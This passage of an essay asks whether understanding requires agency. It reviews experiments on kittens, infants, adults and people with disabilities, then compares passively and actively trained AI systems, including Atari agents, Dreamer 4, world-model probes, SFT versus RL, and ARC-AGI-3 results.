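But this result suggests that the kittens learned something rather narrow. An animal that understood what a drop was should be able to use that knowledge with either eye. These kittens seem instead to have learned the skill of coordinating their legs with one eye, and it isn't surprising that a skill takes practice. Human infants show a similar pattern. Bermejo and colleagues describe work by Karen Adolph, who found that babies who have learned to avoid risky drops when crawling don't automatically avoid them when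 they start to walk.

Held found much the same in adults. He had them wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around in the prisms learned to correct for the shift, but people pushed in a wheelchair did not. In a follow-up, people who drove the wheelchair themselves didn't learn to either. Apparently they needed to practise walking in particular, and controlling where they went wasn't enough.

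### Bored kittens

Other researchers had trouble repeating Held's results. Several found that people adapted to prisms equally well when someone else moved their arm, and a few found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the 1970s, Bermejo and colleagues report, most of the researchers involved thought that moving oneself helps but isn't essential. The psychologist Irving Rock proposed that movement matters only because it lets people pick up certain information.

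The kitten experiment was especially hard to repeat. In 1988, Walk, Shepherd and Miller suggested that the passenger kittens may have paid less attention to their surroundings. In their own study, some kittens watched toy cars race around a track. Others could start a go-cart by lifting their heads, which closed a switch. Both groups could later tell the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side, though neither had walked around in the light. Kittens that had as much light but nothing to hold their attention could not tell the two sides apart.

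The go-cart kittens are not much of a problem for Held because they had some control over their movement, but the kittens that watched toy cars are a bigger one. His defenders can reply that these kittens often turned their heads, which may have taught them about depth. But Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that the kittens in every group could move their heads and eyes. This freedom therefore can't explain by itself why some kittens learned and others didn't. Attention must have made some difference, perhaps by getting the kittens to look around more. Even if head movements were essential, turning to follow a toy car is a very modest form of agency, since the kitten is not experimenting on the car.

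In 2017, Attinger, Wang and Keller ran a version with mice that raises a different problem. They held pairs of mice by the head on large trackballs in front of screens. One mouse's walking controlled its display, while the other mouse's ball and display copied the first's. The visual part of the brain didn't develop normally in the second mouse. But as Froese and Ortiz-Garin observe, this mouse could still try to walk in its own way, so there was no steady relation between what it did and what it saw. The abnormal development might have come from its lack of control or from the lack of a regular pattern to learn from.

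### Feeling a scene through the skin

The same problem affects some of the best-known evidence from people. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a device that turned the picture from a television camera into a pattern of touches on a blind person's back. With practice, users could recognise objects, but they seemed to need to control the camera themselves. A recorded sequence of touches was not enough for them to learn to perceive a scene. Later studies of similar devices have consistently found that people do better when their own movements change what they feel.

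However, someone who sits still while a camera recording plays on her back also doesn't know where the camera is pointing. If the image slides left, she can't tell whether the object moved left or the camera turned right. A fairer test would move her exactly as the active person moves.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin built a box for two blindfolded people, who sat on opposite sides. Each held a device that vibrated according to how far away an object was. A bar joined the devices, so when one person moved hers, the other person's hand moved too. At a beep, the active participant moved her device sideways at a speed she chose, while the passive one let her hand follow. After each five-second trial, both judged which of two objects was wider, one 5 cm across and the other 8 cm.

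Among 35 pairs, the active participants were right 70.8% of the time and the passive ones 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from a 5-point advantage for the passive group to a 2-point advantage for the active group, so acting is unlikely to have given a large benefit, at least in this task.

The task was a poor test of perception, though. Several participants said afterwards that they had counted how long the device vibrated for each object and chosen the one with the longer count. Froese and Ortiz-Garin conclude that these people may not have perceived width at all. That is a fair criticism if the question is whether acting is part of perceptual experience. But the counting is relevant to understanding, because a passive participant who reasons that a wider object takes longer to cross has worked out a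 fact about the world from sensations she didn't control.

The experiment is a weaker test of the developmental reading, because all the participants were adults who had spent about twenty years moving their hands over things. According to the enactivist theory Froese and Ortiz-Garin were testing, people have to move to acquire a perceptual skill but not every time they use it.

### Babies in sticky mittens

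Infants have had much less practice, and some experiments on them test something closer to understanding: whether a baby grasps what another person is trying to do. In a method developed by Amanda Woodward, a baby watches someone repeatedly reach for one of two toys until the baby loses interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. If the baby looks longer when the person reaches for the second toy than when she reaches for the first toy in its new place, the baby presumably saw the earlier reaches as aimed at the first toy and not at the spot where it sat.

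Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach and grasp, don't normally show this pattern. But Amy Needham and her colleagues had found a way to let them pick up Velcro-covered toys, using mittens that stuck to the Velcro. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Needham let some three-month-olds play with the mittens for 200 seconds before the test and let others play only afterwards. The babies who played first looked longer at a reach for the new toy, while the others showed no difference.

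*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) describes two later studies by Sarah Gerson and Woodward that found the same thing. These studies also included babies who only watched someone else with the toys, and watching did not have the same effect as playing. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies in which the mittens changed how babies saw other people's actions, and they consider this effect fairly robust.

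But the babies don't seem to generalize much from what they learn. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) point out that babies trained with mittens attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. In a study described by van den Berg and Gredebäck, Rakison and Krogh used the mittens to test something closer to causal understanding. Babies aged four and a half months watched one ball hit another and then saw the event reversed. Those who had used sticky mittens noticed the reversal, but those who had used ordinary mittens, which didn't stick to the toys, did not. This ability also failed to carry over to new situations.

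It is also unclear how the mittens work, because studies disagree on whether they improve babies' reaching. They would have to if babies learn to reach and then recognise reaching in others, which is the obvious explanation. In Needham's original study, trained babies made seven reaches in four minutes and untrained babies made five. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found five independent studies that tested for an improvement in reaching. Two reported an immediate improvement, one reported a delayed improvement on a different measure, and two found none. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) then trained Swedish three-month-olds for two weeks, as part of a study of 96 babies with methods fixed in advance, and the mittens didn't help them reach (*A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*). *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching in Infancy* describes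 a study in which only babies with *non*-sticky mittens ended up reaching more than babies with no training.

If the babies don't become better at reaching, a new motor skill can hardly explain why they see other people's reaches differently. Perhaps a toy that moves with the baby's hand draws attention to the connection between hands and toys. The baby's own movement would then be a good way to make the connection obvious, but there might be other ways.

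Infants seem to understand something about reaching before they can do it. Liu, Brooks and Spelke ran five experiments, without any mittens, on 152 three-month-olds who could not yet reach for things themselves. *What do infants know about actions they cannot yet perform?* (Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, 2019) reports that the babies watched a person reach over a barrier to an object, which then lit up. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if she still took the roundabout path than if she reached straight for the object, so they apparently expected her to reach efficiently. They didn't show this preference if there was a short gap in space and time between the reach and the light, which suggests that they were responding to a cause and its effect.

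An analysis that combined these experiments with earlier ones found larger effects in babies who had used the mittens. This fits the enhancing reading, on which acting helps babies understand goals but isn't necessary. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that three-month-olds already see a reach as having a goal but don't assume that the goal is a particular object rather than a particular place. If so, a few minutes with the mittens may help babies learn which kind of goal to expect, rather than give them the idea of a goal. Infants can also see goals in actions they will never be able to perform. *Goal representation in the infant brain* notes that many studies have found them attributing goals to non-human agents whose movements are unlike any of their own.

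### Choosing a test or watching one

Older learners can choose their own experiments, so researchers can test whether choosing matters. *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (2003), by Mark Steyvers, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, was one of the earliest studies of how adults learn causal structure by intervening. Participants saw what three imaginary aliens were thinking and had to work out which aliens could read which others' minds. They did better than chance but not very well when they could only observe. They improved substantially when they could put a thought into one alien's head and see which of the others picked it up.

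We should expect this if interventions provide better data, as they did with X and Y. It doesn't show whether people have to make the interventions themselves. To test that, researchers use a yoked design, in which one participant decides what to test and a partner sees the same tests and results. If the first participant learns more than the partner, better data can't be the reason. The carousel was an early example of this design, with walking in place of testing.

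In *The advantage of timely intervention* (2004), David Lagnado and Steven Sloman studied why people learn causes better by intervening than by observing. Their participants had to identify a simple causal system, such as a chain in which one variable affects a second, which affects a third. Those who intervened chose the correct system more often than those who observed, and differences in how informative the data were did not explain the gap. A final experiment suggested that timing did. People who have just set a variable can assume that whatever changes next is probably an effect of what they did. Observers often lack that cue, but only because they aren't told what happened first.

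Even when they see the same interventions, though, people may learn less if someone else chose them. In *The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions* (2006), David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir found that participants learned causal systems better from interventions they had chosen than from ones another learner had chosen. Participants also did worse when they carried out someone else's choices themselves, so physically performing the interventions did not explain the advantage. The disadvantage shrank when the sequence of interventions made it easier to see why the other person had chosen each one.

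Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis offer an explanation in *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014). Suppose one of eight switches works a lamp. Anna suspects the third switch and tries it, but the lamp stays off. Ben, watching, suspects the sixth. Both now have the same evidence, which raises the probability of each remaining switch from one in eight to one in seven. But the test has refuted Anna's hypothesis and barely changed the probability of Ben's. If people can keep only one or two hypotheses in mind, a test is likely to be most useful to the person who chose it. Someone who could keep track of all eight would learn just as much by watching.

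Markant and Gureckis tested this with a task in which people learned to sort objects into two categories. When the categories depended on a single feature, participants who chose which objects to learn about did better than yoked partners who saw the same objects in the same order, though the partners also learned. When the categories depended on a combination of two features, choosing gave no advantage. If choosing helped only by making people more alert, it should have helped in both cases. These results support the view that control helps people learn, but they suggest that the benefit depends on the problem and on the limits of human memory.

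### People who have never done it

Yoked experiments last about an hour and involve people who have acted all their lives. People who have lacked a particular kind of action or sense since birth provide a stronger test of whether it is necessary.

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied a small number of people born with no arms or with severely shortened ones. In eight experiments, these participants recognised, predicted and remembered hand and arm actions as efficiently as people with typical limbs, though with some variation between individuals. Both groups also had a slight tendency to see a moving arm as further along than it was, but only when it was heading for a comfortable position. If we understood what someone's hands are doing by covertly simulating the movement in our own motor system,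 as one popular theory holds, people who have never had hands should find these tasks difficult.

This is strong evidence that people can understand an action they have never been able to perform. The sample was small, but a few clear exceptions can refute a claim that something is *necessary*. Many people born without arms pick things up with their feet, so they know from experience what it is to grasp something. A defender of the claim could point to this, but that would change the claim: understanding hand actions would then require having acted on objects in some way, not necessarily with hands.

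People born blind can act, but they can't experiment with colour, because they can't see what happens when they mix blue paint with yellow. John Locke thought that such a person might learn to repeat facts about colours without really understanding them. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups reasoned similarly about whether two objects of the same kind would share a colour. They thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. This held for made-up objects too, so the blind participants weren't just repeating what they had heard.

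The pattern is almost the opposite of what Locke expected. The blind participants were weaker on isolated facts and stronger on the causal explanations he thought they would lack. Bedny and other colleagues found something similar for words about sight in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019). People born blind made fine distinctions between verbs such as "peek" and "stare", much as sighted people did. They must have learned most of this from what other people said. None of this shows that they know what red looks like, which is what Chalmers's Mary learns when she leaves her room. But they could explain and predict, as most accounts of understanding require.

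Children with severe motor impairments come closest to being unable to act at all. Many children with cerebral palsy have learning difficulties as well as trouble moving, but the damage to the developing brain that causes cerebral palsy could cause both. Spinal muscular atrophy is a better test because it mainly affects the nerve cells that control the muscles. Children with the intermediate form can usually sit but never walk unaided, and those with the most severe form can't sit without support. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues, in *Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy* (2002), tested 96 young people with various forms of the disease and found that their general intelligence was normal. The adolescents did somewhat better than others on abilities that depend on acquired knowledge, perhaps because they had put more effort into learning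 what they could.

These children are strong evidence against the idea that a person must move around and handle things freely to develop ordinary understanding. But most of them could use their hands to some extent, and conventional tests are hard to give to the children who can move least. They could also talk, choose what to look at, and ask someone to bring them a toy. They could even experiment through other people, by asking someone to knock over a tower of blocks and watching it fall.

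### Why nobody has tested a passive learner

No one has studied a person with no control over anything. Bermejo and colleagues doubt that an awake participant can be purely passive. In one of their experiments, blindfolded people learned to reach for a sound while the experimenter moved their arm in a sling. Afterwards one participant said she had been practically asleep, and another said he had closely followed every movement of his arm. The experimenters couldn't tell the difference by watching. A person whose arm is being moved may also be resisting the urge to pull away or trying to guess where her hand will go next.

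An enactivist can therefore accept nearly all of this evidence. Bermejo and colleagues mention patients with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed but can learn to control a computer with brain signals. The researchers count this as self-generated activity, most of it invisible from outside. If directing one's attention is enough to count as activity, every conscious learner is active, and no experiment on people could show that understanding is possible without agency.

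One person understands hands without having had any, another understands colour without seeing it, and a third understands much of the world without walking through it. Together, these cases don't show that anyone could understand without any control over their experience, just as some people living without meat and others without bread doesn't show that anyone can live without food. Perhaps every mind needs some control over its experience, and the kind matters little. A creature raised with no control over anything, even its eyes, might fail to understand anything, though it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the lack of control or the harm done by such an upbringing.

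The evidence gives much less support to the claim that understanding needs *unrestricted* interaction. A child who has never walked has far fewer actions available than other children, and a person born blind can't check for herself anything she has heard about colour. If understanding declined in proportion to such restrictions, both would understand far less than they do. The clearest losses appear in tests of the skill the learner had no chance to practise, as when a kitten has to place its feet using an eye that has never guided them.

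## What AI systems learn with and without acting

Experimenters can't make a person completely passive, but they can easily do this to a computer program. They can train two learning systems on the same data and let only one of them decide what the data will be. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) did this with Atari games, taking the idea from Held and Hein's experiment with kittens.

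The systems used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards. For each screen, a neural network estimated how many points each possible move would eventually bring. The system usually made the move with the highest estimate but occasionally made a random one. In the "tandem" version, an active system learned from its own games, while a passive system of the same design learned from recordings of those games, in the same order. The passive system played only when the researchers tested it.

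Across 57 games, the passive systems usually did much worse than their partners, even though the same data had been enough for the partners to learn well. By halfway through training, a passive system and its partner preferred different moves on more than three quarters of the screens, on average.

In a second experiment, with a more surprising result, the researchers trained a system until it played well, copied it, and then trained the copy on games played by the original, which had stopped learning. The copy quickly got worse at all but the easiest games, even though it started out as good as the original and studied games just like the ones it would have played itself.

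The trouble comes from moves that the active player rarely makes. Suppose it has four moves and, out of 1,000 turns, makes one of them 970 times and each of the others 10 times. A network trained on this record will probably estimate the value of the common move accurately, but it may overestimate one of the rare ones. An active system with the same false estimate would soon try the overrated move, score badly and lower the estimate. The passive system doesn't get that correction, so when it finally plays, it makes the bad move. That takes it to screens that the recordings hardly cover, where its estimates are even less reliable.

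The gap between the passive system and its partner shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive system's data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did. The passive system also did better when its partner made more random moves. It did much better, and in some games just as well as its partner, when it learned to copy its partner's estimates instead of working them out from the recorded rewards. Those estimates cover every move, including the ones the partner seldom makes. The passive system still took no actions during its training, though it relied on a partner that had.

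This was a test of skill, but it also bears on understanding. The passive networks could estimate the results of the play they had seen, but they were wrong about moves the player avoided. On Woodward's account, that is a defect in understanding, because it means wrong answers about what would happen if the player did something else. We should expect such errors when a record leaves out the relevant experiments. Ostrovski and colleagues went further, conjecturing that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data, and that a learner mostly needs some experience of its own unless its designers constrain it strongly in other ways.

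### Learning Minecraft from recordings

In 2021 there were already signs that the size of the record mattered. Other researchers had gotten good results from fixed recordings of Atari games. Ostrovski and colleagues thought this was probably because those recordings held 200 million moves, while their own passive systems learned from the latest million. Since then, passive methods have succeeded at much harder tasks.

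One of these tasks is finding a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make things from them. A player has to gather wood, make tools to mine stone and then iron, and dig for diamonds with an iron pickaxe. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a system called Dreamer 4 to do this from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

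Dreamer 4 first learned a world model, which predicts the next frames of video from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the human players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside its world model. It chose actions, the world model generated the next frames, and training reinforced the choices that led to predicted success. It first played the real game when the researchers tested it.

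In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in only 0.7% of games, or about seven, but no earlier system had found any without playing the real game during training. OpenAI's earlier agent, which had about 100 times as much data, rarely got further than making sticks.

Dreamer 4's practice could be counted as learning by acting, but it couldn't tell the system anything new about Minecraft, because every result came from a model built from other people's recordings. Like going over chess moves in one's head, the practice let the system work out the consequences of what it had already learned, and it helped most with the hardest items. It may also have supplied the self-made experience that Ostrovski and colleagues thought a learner mostly needs. If so, a learner can get that experience without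 any contact with the world. Hafner and colleagues also kept Dreamer 4's choices fairly close to those of the human players, which is one of the constraints the conjecture allows for.

Dreamer 4's design also guards against the kind of mistake made by the model with the prize and the frog, which treated its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize was. When Dreamer 4 practices a task, such as mining a diamond, the part that predicts the next frame has no access to the task. Otherwise it might learn that diamonds tend to turn up in recordings of people mining diamonds, and then predict diamonds whatever the player did. For a similar reason, the world model learned from ordinary play rather than selected successes, which would have made it predict success too often.

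To test the world model on what-if questions, the researchers had a person play inside it and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in Oasis, the best rival model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in a large structure that nobody had built. That may be a fair guess about what players in the recordings did next, but it is a wrong prediction of the effect of placing those blocks. Dreamer 4's model also had faults. It kept track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

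All this still depended on records of the human players' actions as well as video, so Hafner and colleagues tested how many of those records the world model needed. They gave it all the video but the mouse and keyboard actions for only some of it. With 100 hours of actions, it got 85% of the benefit of having them all by one measure of picture accuracy, and the full benefit by another. With 10 hours, it got 53% and 75% on the same measures. In another test, they provided actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, and not for two strange regions, one full of lava and the other of black towers. The model had only seen video of these regions, but it could still predict fairly well what a player's actions would do there.

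*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system from Meta with a similar division of labour in the physical world. The system trained first on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions, and then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. The researchers then installed it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. Given a picture of the desired result, it could plan how to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere.

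A model trained only on video has no way to connect a command to the movement of a robot arm, so *V-JEPA 2* also needed a much smaller set of robot recordings, 62 hours in all. But most of what these systems learn about how objects behave seems to come from watching. Even the 62 hours show other robots at work, so *V-JEPA 2* did not select those actions either.

### What passively trained models represent

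A system might predict well without having a model of the world, as LOOK-UP did with its table of falling objects. Researchers have therefore tried to find out what is inside systems that only learned to predict.

The best-known early study used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of games, with no images of the board and no rules. The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The researchers then trained a second small network, called a "probe", to predict the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of the squares.

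A probe can find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the model's internal activity so that the probe indicated a different board, such as one with a disc flipped from black to white. The model's predictions then mostly fitted the altered board. So the model had formed something like a board from lists of moves, and used it to predict which moves could come next. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler probe worked if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

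Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) proposed two harder tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. A system that tracks position should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and it should distinguish sequences that lead to different positions. The researchers trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always gave legal turns and usually found a working route between two points. But they did badly on the new tests, and when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over other streets. In one case, forcing a detour at about one turn in a hundred cut the success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

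These results count against treating good predictions as proof of a good world model. They give less support to the view that the missing ingredient is agency, because all the models learned passively and some still did much better than others. Models trained on the quickest routes did worst, and one trained on random wandering did much better, though even its map was not coherent. The pattern was the same in Othello, where a model trained on random legal games came closer to tracking the board than one trained on champions' games. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive systems also learned more from a partner that made more random moves. An expert's record contains few mistakes, and a learner may need to see mistakes, even if someone else makes them.

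In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues tested a model of planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained it on the orbits of millions of simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law the first time. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a formula with no physical meaning, and the formula changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. In Freeborn's terms, the model was closer to Tycho Brahe's tables than to Newton. Letting the model act on the planets seems unlikely to have fixed this, since Newton found his law without doing so.

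Passive training could also give a model a good grasp of some concepts and a poor grasp of others. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. Some ratings were of qualities such as how pleasant or abstract the thing is, others of how much people experience it through each of the senses, and others of how much they experience it by moving some part of the body. The models agreed with people most on qualities such as pleasantness, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models also trained on images agreed better on ratings related to vision.

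An embodied theorist would predict this pattern. One reading is that language models lack part of the concept of kicking because they have never kicked anything. But the ratings are reports about human experience, and a system could misjudge how much a word reminds people of their feet and still be able to say what happens to a ball when someone kicks it. The visual ratings also improved through exposure to pictures, which is passive. Video of people moving might similarly improve the movement ratings, in which case the models lacked data rather than agency.

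### Other people's examples and one's own attempts

Developers of language models face a practical version of the same question when they teach a trained model something new. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second method involves a small amount of agency, since the model's later behaviour depends on the results of what it tried.

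Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a card game, the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15%, while fine-tuning on examples lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the researchers trained the model with compass directions and tested it with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from about 81% to 92%, while fine-tuning on examples lowered it to about 1%.

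Two findings weaken this support for learning by doing. Reinforcement learning worked only after the model had learned from examples how to set out its answers. Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues (2025) returned to the card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and found that much of the failure came from wording the instructions the same way in every example, which taught the model to ignore them. With more varied instructions and written-out reasoning, models trained on examples handled new rules about as well as models trained by reinforcement learning. Explanations had helped Lampinen and colleagues' passive learners in much the same way.

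Practice also does less damage to the model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal trained models on new tasks by both methods. When the two methods had taught a task equally well, the models that learned from their own attempts had usually forgotten less. How much a model forgot depended on how far its answers on the new task had moved from those it would have given before training.

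Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. Before training, the model gives A 60% of the time, B 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Fine-tuning on examples that all use B trains the model to give an answer it rarely gave before. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever correct answers the model gives, and most of these are A. The KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones measures the size of the change. It is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, for a model that always gives B, and log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.7 bits, for a model that always gives A. The smallest change that removes all the wrong answers keeps A and B in their old proportions and comes to about 0.6 bits.

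If that is why practice helps, the model's own activity matters only because it leads to a nearby solution. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a simple task by constructing examples as close as possible to what the model already did. A model trained on these examples forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. So practice was a convenient way to find suitable examples, which a teacher who knew the model well enough could also have supplied.

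Another method combines examples with practice. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and other colleagues had a model write its own answer to a question, then adjusted the answer's probabilities towards those the model would have assigned if shown an expert's example. This worked better than training the model to copy the example directly, and the model forgot less. As with Dreamer 4, practice helped even though the model received no new information from the world.

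In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek ran something like a tandem experiment on mathematics and got the opposite result to Ostrovski's. It started with two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. One copy practised by reinforcement learning. The other learned from about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had itself learned by reinforcement learning. On a set of difficult competition problems, the copy that practised got 47% right, and the copy that learned from examples got 72.6%.

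The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second copy learned from a stronger model while the first had only its own attempts to learn from, and longer practice might have narrowed the gap. Still, it shows that a passive learner can do better than an active one of the same size if its examples are good enough. These examples contained written reasoning as well as answers, whereas the Atari recordings contained only moves and rewards. But producing the examples still required practice, which DeepSeek-R1 had done.

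### Exploring unfamiliar games

All these systems learned, actively or passively, before their tests began. ARC-AGI-3, part of a series started by the researcher François Chollet, measures whether a system can learn *during* the test by acting. The first two tests consist of static puzzles, in which the solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes these two tests as measuring "passive" intelligence.

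*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. The games use no words or familiar symbols, and later levels usually require the player to combine things learned on earlier ones. The designers required that a program making random moves win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they accepted occasional lucky wins on a game's easy first level.

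ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If *h* is the number of actions a fairly typical human needs to complete a level and *a* is the number the AI needs, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for systems that do better than the human. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the system doesn't complete counts as zero. A system that completed every level with twice as many actions as a person would score 25%, so a low score doesn't always mean that the system failed to work out the games.

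This makes ARC-AGI-3 an unusual test of agency, because it rewards acting as little as possible. Only moves in the game count against the score, not thinking, so the systems that score well are those that learn a great deal from each move.

When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models could hardly do it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize then changed the human baseline from the second best of ten players to a more typical player. In the revised results, published in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

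Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. At the same setting, Opus 5 scored 88.3% on the harder of the two sets of static puzzles. These figures use different scales, so we can't compare them directly, but a model that had nearly mastered the static puzzles was still some way from playing the games as efficiently as a person.

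In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to connect every company's models to the games. This harness lets a model pass written notes to itself from one move to the next. With a different harness that also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, Astra scored up to 99.9%. With that second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

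At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. Its training and available moves were the same both times, but the harnesses differed in how much of its own reasoning it could keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Sol could retain its reasoning, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. This fits Hills and Grimm's view that limiting thought harms understanding more than limiting action does.

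Astra's notes also give some idea of what it learned. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where the objects were, what each control did, and which moves to make next. In a separate trial that let it write and run programs, it built a small library for a maze game with guards. It started with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat and then for the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The result is a world model that people can read, built from what Astra learned by acting.

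But acting successfully doesn't require a world model. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players, to show that nobody should trust scores on those games. In another demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a strategy that researchers had built into its harness and 0% without it, so most of the understanding was the researchers'. On a different game it scored 0% either way.

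The games are also simpler than the real world. ARC Prize points out that each has fixed rules, a definite goal, and no element of chance. It does not claim that a nearly perfect score amounts to general intelligence.

### Which part of the training deserves the credit

Astra's score doesn't settle the dispute between advocates of passive learning and advocates of agency, because the leading models have been trained both ways. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pretraining is passive, since the model learns to predict data that it didn't choose. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts, which may include running programs and using a web browser. An advocate of passive learning could therefore say that a model trained mostly on text turned out to be able to explore, while an advocate of agency could say that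 models began to do well only when developers trained them to act.

Dreamer 4 has the same mixture. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview whose later editions cover Dreamer 4, notes that Dreamer 4's training resembles a language model's. Both first learn from a large collection of human data and then improve through practice they generate themselves. One can at least tell which part of Dreamer 4 predicts the world and which part chooses actions, whereas a language model uses the same network for both.

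Evidence suggests that neither passive learning nor practice would have been enough by itself. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models with pretraining alone still do poorly even on the first set of static puzzles, and that progress came when models learned to reason at length before answering. It adds that such reasoning works well only in subjects that the pretraining covered and in which the model could check its answers exactly during training. So practice seems to depend on what the model has already learned passively. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who predict an "era of experience", expect the balance to shift towards practice, but the current results don't show how far it could shift.

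Developers may have prepared their models for this kind of game, which could also explain the later scores on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. That doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on similar games, but Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found signs of some such preparation. On his games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game built on common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

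A player that can state the rules before it moves has recognised the type of game rather than learned the rules by exploring, perhaps because it played thousands of similar games in training or read about them. Something similar had already happened with the static puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle without being told which number stood for which colour, presumably because it had seen such puzzles before.

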